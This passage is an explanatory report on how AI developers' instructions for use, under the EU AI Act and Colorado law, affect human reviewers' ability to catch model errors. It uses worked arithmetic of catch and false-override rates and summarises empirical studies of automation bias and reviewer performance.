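# Can a developer write instructions that make a downstream human reviewer effective?

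## Who writes instructions for human reviewers, and how review is measured

Many banks, hospitals and employers use another company's AI system to predict whether loan applicants will repay, mark suspicious areas on scans or rank job applications. Often a person reviews the output before the organisation acts on it, in the hope of catching the system's mistakes. The company that built the system can try to help this reviewer by writing down what the system is for, how accurate it is, where it tends to fail and how to check its output.

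The developer (called the provider in EU law) is the company that builds the system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the reviewer is the person at the deployer who checks the outputs and may overrule them. The developer's written guidance is called the instructions for use. Their effect on review depends on people as much as on software, and instructions can be accurate and lawful without making reviewers any better at catching errors.

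In a fictional example, a developer sells a bank a loan-scoring tool that reads personal loan applications and recommends approving or refusing each one. A loan officer at the bank sees both the recommendation and the file, then makes the decision.

The developer's instructions reach this bank with the contract, and the people most likely to read them work in purchasing, legal and risk management. The loan officer may get a training session, a colleague's one-page summary, or nothing. Sometimes one firm builds another firm's model into its own product, which puts two companies between the people who know the model's faults and the person who has to spot them.

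### What the EU AI Act requires of developer and deployer

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools for credit assessment and hiring, and many medical devices. Articles 13, 14 and 26 divide the work of human review between developer and deployer.

Article 13 is about the text. In the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, current to 27 July 2026, the developer must supply instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". The reviewer does not appear. The third paragraph sets the minimum contents:

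- the developer's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested and that a deployer can expect, with the metrics, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
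- where applicable or appropriate, what the system can provide to explain its output, how it performs on particular groups of people, what input data it needs, and how to interpret the output;
- changes to the system that the developer fixed in advance, at the first conformity assessment;
- the human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output;
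- computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

On a plain reading, this list would not be satisfied by a general warning, meaning a statement that the system can be wrong, with or without an error rate, that does not identify the cases. The developer must also give the circumstances that affect accuracy, which comes close to a failure description, meaning a statement of the kinds of case on which the model tends to be wrong. But the required level of detail is open. "Accuracy may fall when input data are incomplete" and "the tool underrates applicants whose income varies from month to month" both name a circumstance. A developer could defend either as compliant, although only the second gives a loan officer something to look for.

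Article 14 does reach the reviewer, though by way of the deployer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output;
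- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The item on automation bias is the only one that describes a state of mind rather than something a reviewer can do with a case or a machine. A loan officer may be fully aware of the tendency and still give in to it when busy.

The developer can meet these aims through features it builds into the system, measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 14 prescribes a review procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other uses, such as assessing a loan or a scan, the developer has to work out the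 procedure itself.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The Austrian regulator RTR similarly describes providers as responsible for the basic oversight tools and deployers as responsible for the people who carry out the oversight.

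Article 26 does not oblige the deployer to show the instructions to the reviewer, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the developer indicated. The developer still has some leverage. If the instructions list "give this page to every loan officer" as an oversight measure, a bank that doesn't hand out the page will find it harder to argue that it uses the tool in accordance with the instructions. It is uncertain how much weight that argument would have against the bank's freedom to organise its own work. A financial institution that follows the internal-governance rules of financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

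### When the EU duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were delayed. According to the National Law Review, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments do not change the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26.

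Two other provisions of the Omnibus may matter more to a developer than the delay. Under the first, a high-risk system already on the market before its date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the fictional loan tool first went on sale in autumn 2027 and its design stayed the same, its developer could therefore keep selling it for years without Article 13 instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The second provision covers medical devices and other regulated products. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, and in those areas it may limit particular duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The instructions for a diagnostic tool might therefore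 follow medical-device law in part.

A softer duty, already in force, requires developers and deployers to take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge their staff need to work with AI. Since the Omnibus, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Older guidance, including RTR's, still describes a duty to ensure a sufficient level.

The Omnibus also contains a new duty for developers to pass on "known limitations and failure modes" to other developers. When another firm takes over the legal role of provider, for example by substantially modifying a system, the original provider must give it this information, unless the original provider had clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The phrase is more direct than anything in Article 13, and the same information would be useful to a loan officer.

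### Colorado's version

In the United States, Colorado has a comparable law that starts sooner. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about lending, employment, health care and several other fields. From 1 January 2027 a developer must make available to each deployer, in a reasonably understandable form:

- the intended uses, and the known harmful or inappropriate ones;
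- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the tool;
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, "meaningful human review";
- the information that the deployer needs for its own disclosures to consumers.

The developer must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. This matters for instructions that describe a model's weaknesses, because an update can change those weaknesses.

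Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is more demanding than anything in Article 26. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it, so it would not be enough for only the legal department to have information about the limitations.

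However, consumers have a right to such a review only after an adverse outcome, if they ask for it, and "to the extent commercially reasonable". An applicant whom the loan tool wrongly refuses may request a review, but nobody requests one after a wrong approval. The AI Act, by contrast, requires oversight throughout the period of use.

Enforcement will probably be lenient at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a developer or deployer 60 days to cure a violation, where a cure is possible, before bringing any action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill. The attorney general must also adopt rules on consumer disclosures and human review by 1 January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first draft in August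 2026 and a hearing on 26 October. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft would require developers to give deployers a meaningful understanding of the tool's limitations. It would also require a firm that builds another developer's tool into its own product to make reasonable efforts to obtain the upstream documentation and pass on the necessary parts.

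An interim draft followed on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses had asked for more time and received only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the law's start date.

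California's rules for automated decisions, which begin on the same day, apply only where a business decides without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business with such a reviewer falls outside the rules, which gives it a reason to have one, at least nominally. Neither the AI Act nor the Colorado statute specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch, and it is hard to say whether anyone can test compliance without such a figure.

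### Where instructions rank among risk controls

Safety engineers have long treated written warnings as the last control to use. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets an order of priority for manufacturers. They should first make the design safe, then add protective measures in the device or its manufacture where that is not enough, and then provide safety information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9(5) of the AI Act has nearly the same order. The developer must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate, and provide the Article 13 information and, where appropriate, training for deployers.

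If the fictional loan tool does underrate applicants whose income varies from month to month, the developer could retrain the model on more such applicants, have the tool withhold its recommendation when the income pattern is irregular and send the file to an officer for a full assessment, or add a paragraph to the instructions. Retraining, if it works, helps every such applicant at every bank. Withholding the recommendation helps whenever the software detects the pattern. The paragraph helps only if the bank passes it on and the officer reads it, remembers it, recognises the pattern in a particular file, and has the time and nerve to overrule the tool, though each of these steps will fail in some cases.

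Human review is hard to place in this order. If the developer contributes only text to the review, the control is only as strong as that text and belongs at the bottom. Developers will still want to present review as a control measure, and Article 14 gives some support for that. Instructions have value because some errors survive retraining and no software rule can detect all of them. But under this order, a developer who knows of a fixable fault should fix it before describing it.

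### Two ways of relying too much

Psychologists divide automation bias errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the officer refuses a loan because the loan tool recommends it, even though the payslips in the file show a steady and sufficient income. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. If the bank also uses software to flag forged documents and it misses a forged payslip, an officer who has come to depend on the flags may never look at the payslip.

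Different sentences in the instructions would address errors of commission and errors of omission. To avoid errors of commission, the officer needs a reason to give the payslips more weight than the recommendation. Avoiding errors of omission requires a reason to open the payslips when nothing on the screen prompts the officer to. That reason is harder to supply because the cases without a flag are usually the great majority, and nearly all of them are fine.

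Reviewers can also fail by overruling a system that was right. The list in Article 14 includes over-reliance but not this error. Colorado's statute says the reviewer must not default to the system's output, but it has no matching provision on groundless overrides. Yet the net effect of review depends on both errors, and when the model is fairly accurate, groundless overrides affect it far more.

### The arithmetic of review

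Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Let *e* be the model's own error rate. If the decision is a plain yes or no, overruling a wrong output always gives the right decision and overruling a right one always gives a wrong decision. The errors that remain after review are then the model errors that the reviewer missed plus the new errors that the reviewer made:

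final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than *e*, and a line of algebra turns that condition into

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Suppose the loan tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, so *e* is 5%. The right-hand side is then 0.95/0.05, or 19, so review reduces errors only if the reviewer's catch rate is more than 19 times the false override rate. An officer who catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations fixes 20 of the 50 errors but adds 19 new ones (2% of 950). At six minutes a file, the bank ends up with 49 wrong decisions instead of 50 after 100 hours of review.

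| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors left | Errors added | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 50 | 40% | 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | 6 | 19.8 | 25.8 |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 120 | 16 | 136 |

Cutting the false override rate from 2% to 1% does almost as much good as raising the catch rate from 40% to 60%. A writer of instructions should worry most about the row with a 60% catch rate and a 4% false override rate. It could describe the same officer after reading a stern warning that the tool makes mistakes. The officer would be more suspicious and catch more errors, but the bank's decisions would be worse than with no review at all. An officer who was suspicious but had no sense of which recommendations were wrong would do even more harm.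 Overruling a random 10% of all recommendations would catch 5 errors and create 95.

The bottom two rows show the effect of the model's accuracy. An officer who prevents about as many errors as they add when the model is wrong in 5% of cases greatly reduces errors when it is wrong in 20%, and more than doubles them when it is wrong in 1%. A developer that improves its model without revisiting the instructions may turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one.

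If all errors count equally, review helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The officer in the example is right in 20 of 39 overrides.

The formula assumes that the reviewer sees every case. If officers open only the refusals, they catch none of the wrong approvals, which still count among the model's errors. The formula also does not apply directly to outputs with many possible values, such as an interest rate or a ranking, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. Finally, it gives all errors equal weight, although in lending some are worse than others.

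To allow for unequal costs, let *a* be the average cost of the errors that the reviewer corrects and *b* the average cost of the errors that the reviewer adds. Review is then worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's time, if

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)*b* / (*e* × *a*)

Suppose turning away a good customer costs the bank 1 unit and a bad loan costs it 5. If all of the officer's 39 overrides change approvals into refusals, the officer prevents 20 bad loans, saving 100 units, and turns away 19 good customers, losing 19, so review gains the bank 81 units. If all 39 change refusals into approvals, the officer approves 20 good customers, gaining 20 units, and grants 19 bad loans, losing 95, so review loses the bank 75 units. The catch rate and the false override rate are the same in both cases.

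Those are the bank's costs. For an applicant, a wrong refusal may be much worse than the other error, and a regulator concerned with fundamental rights might agree. A developer that sells to fifty banks cannot know how each one weighs the two errors, but it can ask each bank to decide this before it writes instructions on how readily loan officers should overrule the tool.

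## Which model errors a reviewer can catch

A loan officer can correct only errors that leave some sign before the decision, so the catch rate can't exceed the share of errors that do. A developer usually has a list of known errors from its tests, pilot projects and customers' complaints. Before writing guidance, it should go through that list and identify what would have revealed each error to someone at the bank.

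A reviewer can catch some errors because the case file contradicts the output, and others because the reviewer has outside information, meaning relevant facts about the case that the model did not use. Some errors appear only as a pattern across many cases, each of which looks reasonable alone. Others can be recognized only once the outcome is known, months or years later. The examples in this table are invented.

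| What reveals the error | Lending | Hiring | Clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case file | The tool treats a monthly salary as a yearly one and recommends refusal, although the payslips are in the file | The tool marks an applicant as lacking a licence that appears on page two of the CV | An AI-drafted reply recommends a painkiller to a patient whose record lists an allergy to it |
| Outside information | The officer knows that the applicant's employer announced a closure last week | The recruiter knows that an unfamiliar foreign certificate is equivalent to the required one | The physician sees that the patient is pale and breathless, while the model has only laboratory values |
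| A pattern across many cases | The tool refuses slightly too many renters in one district | The tool scores applicants with a career break a few points too low | The tool misses more tumours on images from one make of scanner |
| A later outcome | A sound borrower loses their job a year after approval and defaults | A well-qualified hire leaves after two months | A tumour appears a year after a scan on which nobody can find it, even in hindsight |

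A fact counts as outside information if the model doesn't read it, even if it is in the file. For example, if a loan tool reads only the application form, a letter from the applicant's employer is outside information even when the file contains it. The loan officer needs to know what the tool reads to use such information well, because otherwise they can't tell what it missed. The instructions should therefore explain what the tool reads, as well as where to look for contradictions in the file.

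Instructions for reviewing individual cases can't help a reviewer catch an error that appears only as a pattern across cases. Suppose 8% of the tool's refusals of renters in one district are wrong, compared with 5% elsewhere. An officer who knows this still can't tell which refusals are wrong, and overruling all of them would be a mistake 92% of the time. The developer or the bank's risk team, who can see all the cases together, will have to fix the error by retraining the tool or changing its threshold.

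A reviewer can use an error pattern, though, if the developer finds a sign that separates the wrong outputs from the right ones. The fictional tool's errors on applicants whose income varies from month to month may well have first appeared as an unexplained cluster in the test results. Once the developer traces the cluster to irregular income, an officer can recognise these cases from bank statements.

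A reviewer also can't catch errors that only a later outcome reveals, and many of these aren't faults that anyone could have fixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnosis, where people can in principle know the truth at the time, from forecasts of what people will do, where any human or machine will make some mistakes. Lending and hiring are mostly forecasting, and the evidence they produce is one-sided. A bank learns when an approved borrower defaults, but it never learns that a refused applicant would have repaid. A list of known errors drawn from repayment records will therefore contain many wrong approvals and hardly any wrong refusals.

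Public benefits decisions, which are similar to a loan officer's work, provide a real example of this sorting. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checks on decisions about US food benefits before the state pays them. Caseworkers and applicants, rather than a model, made most of the mistakes. State auditors review a random sample of cases and record where in the case each payment error occurred and what caused it. Chohlas-Wood divided the causes by whether software that reads the case documents could flag the error for a human reviewer. Data-entry slips, arithmetic mistakes and ignored information were classed as errors the software could flag, but income that the applicant never reported was not, because it usually leaves no trace in the documents.

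That division is the author's assumption, and the results depended heavily on it. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above the 6% error rate at which states must pay part of the benefit costs. Reviewing only the flagged discrepancies brought 19 of them below it. Assuming that the documents reveal fewer of the errors lowered that number to 14, and assuming that they also reveal unreported income raised it to all 27. A developer that guesses this share for its own tool could be just as wrong. It would do better to keep an error log like the auditors' records, with the cause and location of each error.

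### When a sign justifies an override

Suppose the developer has found a warning sign that a reviewer can see. If overriding a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the reviewer should override only when the model is more likely wrong than right, given everything the reviewer can see. A sign that merely makes an error more likely than usual isn't enough.

Let *s* be the share of wrong outputs that carry the sign, *t* the share of right outputs that carry it, and *e* the model's error rate. Then

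share of marked outputs that are wrong = *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*t*)

This exceeds one half when *s*/*t* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is also the earlier condition for review to reduce errors. The conditions match because an officer who overrides exactly when the sign is present has a catch rate of *s* and a false override rate of *t*.

The loan tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If a sign appears in 40% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones, it marks 20 wrong cases and 19 right ones, so overriding all 39 reduces the total by only one error, as in the earlier example. If the sign instead appears in 10% of the right outputs, it marks 20 wrong cases and 95 right ones. A marked case is then more than three times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but the tool is still right in five out of six marked cases, so the sign justifies at most a closer look.

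| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Sign in wrong outputs | Sign in right outputs | Marked and wrong | Marked and right | Share of marked outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | 4 | 19.8 | 17% |
| 200 | 40% | 2% | 80 | 16 | 83% |

Developers can easily get this wrong, because complaints and incident reports cover only the model's errors. An engineer who finds irregular income in 20 of 50 known errors also needs to count how often it appears among the 950 correct outputs before putting it in the instructions. The small sample is another problem. With only 50 errors, the true figure behind the 40% could easily be 30% or 50%, and the share of marked cases that are wrong would then be 44% or 57%.

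A reviewer can turn a weak sign of error into a good reason to refuse by checking further. Suppose the 115 marked cases in the second row are all approvals, and the officer phones each applicant's employer. The employer cannot confirm the job in 16 of the 20 wrong approvals and 9 of the 95 correct ones. Refusing those 25 applicants would fix 16 errors and add 9, whereas refusing all 115 would fix 20 and add 95. The developer should therefore instruct the officer to phone the employer when this sign appears, and not to refuse an applicant because of the sign alone.

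Unequal costs change the threshold for overriding the model. If correcting an error saves *a* and adding one costs *b*, an override is worthwhile when the chance that the model is wrong exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). With the bank's earlier figures of 5 units for a bad loan and 1 for a lost good customer, an officer should turn an approval into a refusal when that chance is above 17%, but a refusal into an approval only when it is above 83%. Even refusing all 115 applicants would gain the bank 5 units. Calling first and refusing 25 would gain it 71 units, before the cost of the calls, and would spare 86 good applicants a groundless refusal.

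### The call screeners in Allegheny County

The best-known field evidence that people can notice a model's errors comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses hundreds of items of administrative data to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" label, which meant workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

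A technical fault made database queries return zeros instead of a family's real history, so the model calculated some scores from wrong inputs. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions.

The workers' decisions followed the corrected scores, which they never saw, more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and around 30% when it was not. The results of the investigations suggest that this was good judgement. In the same score range, social workers opened a case or offered services for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the rest.

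The result was weaker for scores that were too high. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 43% of those where only a wrong score had triggered it. They overrode wrong labels more often, but they also overrode many correct ones. Not all of those overrides were mistakes, since a worker might have a good reason to close a high-risk case, such as a recent investigation. Below the top of the scale, the researchers found no clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores.

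The information available to the workers probably explains much of this. They had heard the call, which the model had no access to, and they could open the administrative records that supplied the tool's inputs. When the tool wrongly counted a family's earlier contacts with the service as zero, they could still look up the correct history. But they may often have reacted to an alarming call without suspecting that the score was wrong.

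De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test written guidance. They studied past decisions and didn't compare workers who had been given a description of the fault with workers who hadn't. The existing guidelines favored following the score, since they strongly encouraged investigation of the highest-scoring cases. The researchers credit the workers' access to the original data and their experience of deciding without a score. They suggest that listing the model's inputs beside the score might have exposed the fault or persuaded workers to stop opening the records. They leave open whether people hired after the tool's arrival would do as well. Although a developer can't supply years of practice, it can make access to the original records a condition of use.

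### Weighing a fact the model did not use

A reviewer who has information the model lacks may not use it well. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to keep the weights roughly constant whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting.

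Suppose the loan tool also displayed a default risk, and an officer always settled halfway between the tool's figure and their own. The officer would move too far from the tool's figure in some cases and not far enough in others. For one applicant, the tool gives 10% and the officer, after reading the same papers, thinks 20%. The officer has no extra information and should probably stay near 10%, but settles on 15%. For another applicant, the tool gives 10% and the officer thinks 40%, having just heard that the applicant's employer is closing. The tool's figure doesn't account for the closure, so the right answer is probably near 40%, but the officer settles on 25%.

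Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found this bias in an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. The bias raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and the error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging altogether, so that only their private information determined how far they departed from the algorithm. This reduced the error by 34%.

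This is encouraging for a developer, because a list of inputs is quick to write and doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A version for the loan officer might read: "The tool uses the application form, the credit report and the last three payslips. It does not read letters or notes from conversations." For a scan reader, the useful part would be what the model does not receive, such as the patient's history or earlier scans. But the participants were forecasting demand online and could move a number slightly up or down, while a loan officer has to either accept a recommendation or overturn it, so a developer shouldn't expect one paragraph to improve the catch rate by 25%.

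The question the reviewer is asked may also matter. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use. In simplified mathematical models, the adjustment question leads to more accurate predictions, because human judgement contains random error. Intuitively, someone who produces a whole forecast adds this error to the parts that the algorithm already handles well.

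Inviting reviewers to use outside information carries a risk, because people overrate what they know. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports fact-checking experiments in which participants responded too little to AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who imperfectly combines private information with a recommendation, and highlights "correlation neglect", which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. An officer who sees a low salary and a recommendation to refuse may count them as two separate reasons to refuse, when the tool recommended refusal because of the salary. The list of inputs should help here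 too, if the officer checks it.

### Measuring what a reviewer's information is worth

A developer may assume that loan officers know useful things about their customers. Several recent methods can test this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of extra information as the improvement it would allow if a perfectly rational person used it on top of the decisions already available:

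value of *V* given *D* = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

Here *D* is the existing set of decisions, such as the tool's recommendations, *V* is the extra information, and *R* is the best average result anyone could achieve with what is in the brackets.

The warning signs from the loan example show how strict this measure is. If all mistakes are equally bad, an officer who always follows the tool makes 950 right decisions in 1,000. The sign that appears in 40% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones raises the best achievable result by only one, to 951. The sign that appears in 10% of right outputs adds nothing by itself, because a rational officer who saw it would still follow the tool.

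An analyst can estimate the value from records by training two models to predict the outcome, one from the tool's outputs alone and one from the outputs together with the reviewers' judgements, and then comparing the decisions that each model would support. If the second model supports better decisions, the reviewers' judgements contain information that the tool's outputs lack. Guo and colleagues applied this method to chest X-rays, with blood tests as the outcome. The radiologists' written reports added value to all five image models they tried, and each model added value to the reports.

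The measure gives an upper limit, and people can fall far short of it. In data on people judging whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value and the participants' unaided judgements about 15%. When participants could see the AI's prediction, their judgements still carried only about 30%, so they left much of the available information unused. Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people guessed house prices with help from one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features that the participants could not interpret, so it had more than twice as much information to add to their guesses. It reduced their average error by only slightly more than the other model did, 6.24 percentage points against 5.96.

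Two other methods address the simpler question of whether reviewers know anything that the model's inputs don't capture. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes comparing the best result achievable from those inputs alone with the best result once people's recorded decisions are added. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test statistically whether a person's forecasts contain expertise that no algorithm could reproduce from the same inputs. They applied the test to emergency physicians and a common risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and they argue from the results that experts should work alongside an algorithm even where it easily outperforms them. They call such expertise necessary for a useful partnership, but someone still has to find a way to bring it into the decision.

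All these methods need data on outcomes, and preferably a record of what reviewers thought before they saw the tool's output. A developer that has never run a pilot won't have either kind of data. In lending, there are also no repayment records for refused applicants, so it is hard to assess the value of an officer's reasons for overturning a refusal. A pilot with a few banks could still show whether officers know anything useful about the applicants the tool approves.

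### Visible errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers often miss errors even when they have everything they need to spot them. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which was familiar work for them, and deliberately included errors in some of the drafts. According to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and roughly the same share of the omissions, where a draft lacked something it should have contained.

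Omissions do seem to be harder for AI reviewers to catch, as one might expect, since a missing sentence gives the reader nothing to notice. Fox and colleagues had language models check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. When the models compared a flawed note with the correct version, they scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time if a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. So a developer can't simply rely on a second model to find omissions.

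Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound ones. By the override condition, it would flag more flawed notes than sound ones only if at least a tenth of all notes had an omission. These rates come from a purpose-built test set, and the thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial products.

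Judging by the physicians' figures, reviewers will probably catch far fewer errors than the maximum possible. Suppose the developer sorts the loan tool's 50 errors and finds that officers could detect 25 from the file and 10 from outside information, while the other 15 appear only as patterns or later outcomes. The highest possible catch rate is then 70%. If officers notice 30% of the 35 errors they could catch, about the same share as the physicians did, they catch 10 or 11, or about 21% of all 50. To do more good than harm, they would have to wrongly override no more than 10 of the 950 correct recommendations.

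## Telling reviewers how often the model is wrong

The easiest instruction for a developer to write is a one-sentence warning that the model makes mistakes, with or without an error rate. For the fictional loan tool, it might read "About 5% of recommendations are wrong." Article 13 already requires the developer to report accuracy, and the warning fits on a login screen. In several experiments, people who read a similar warning became more careful, but there is much less evidence that they made better decisions.

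### A diagnosis task with a built-in error

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments, having published their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictional disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. For 60 images, a simulated AI recommended a positive or negative diagnosis. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same proportions of dark and light cells. The first ten recommendations were all correct, so participants had no early reason to distrust the AI. They then classified 25 more images without the AI.

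Experiment 1 had 175 students in three groups. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and the third got no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded. For Experiments 2 and 3, they recruited adults online and replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows the share of images that people misclassified, counting only the type of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

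| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In Experiment 1, people who read "20% wrong" caught 87% of the AI's errors, compared with 71% for people who got no figure. The extra caution doesn't seem to have led to more mistakes on the images that the AI got right, since every group misclassified only 1% to 2% of them.

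These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The three groups differed overall, but the only significant difference between two groups was in the second block of trials, where the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group given no figure. That block contained the last five of the ten images that the AI got wrong. By then the group given no figure had begun to follow the AI more, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed as cautious as before. No groups differed significantly in the first block, or in the third, when the AI was off.

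Vicente and Matute conclude that a developer should emphasise the error rate rather than the accuracy. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other in any block. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that the choice between "80% correct" and "20% incorrect" affected how people used an aid for spotting a letter among other letters. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found that people were less willing to accept an AI's suggestions when given either figure than when given none, with no difference between the two figures. Stating the error rate is still a reasonable choice, since it takes no extra effort and none of these results favours stating the accuracy instead.

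Afterwards, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group given no figure came closest, with an average of 22%. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. So the group with the most accurate estimate also followed the AI's mistakes most often. They had evidently noticed that it made errors but kept accepting them. If the figure helped, it probably did so by making people cautious early rather than by correcting a false belief about the AI.

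In Experiment 2, which had 198 participants, those who read the general warning made significantly fewer errors, both while using the AI and after it was turned off. In Experiment 3, which used the same wording with 243 participants, the error rates of warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly while they were using the AI. Chance could explain much of the difference between the two results. A rough pooling of the published averages suggests that the warning prevented about 9 errors per 100 of these images, but the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 16.

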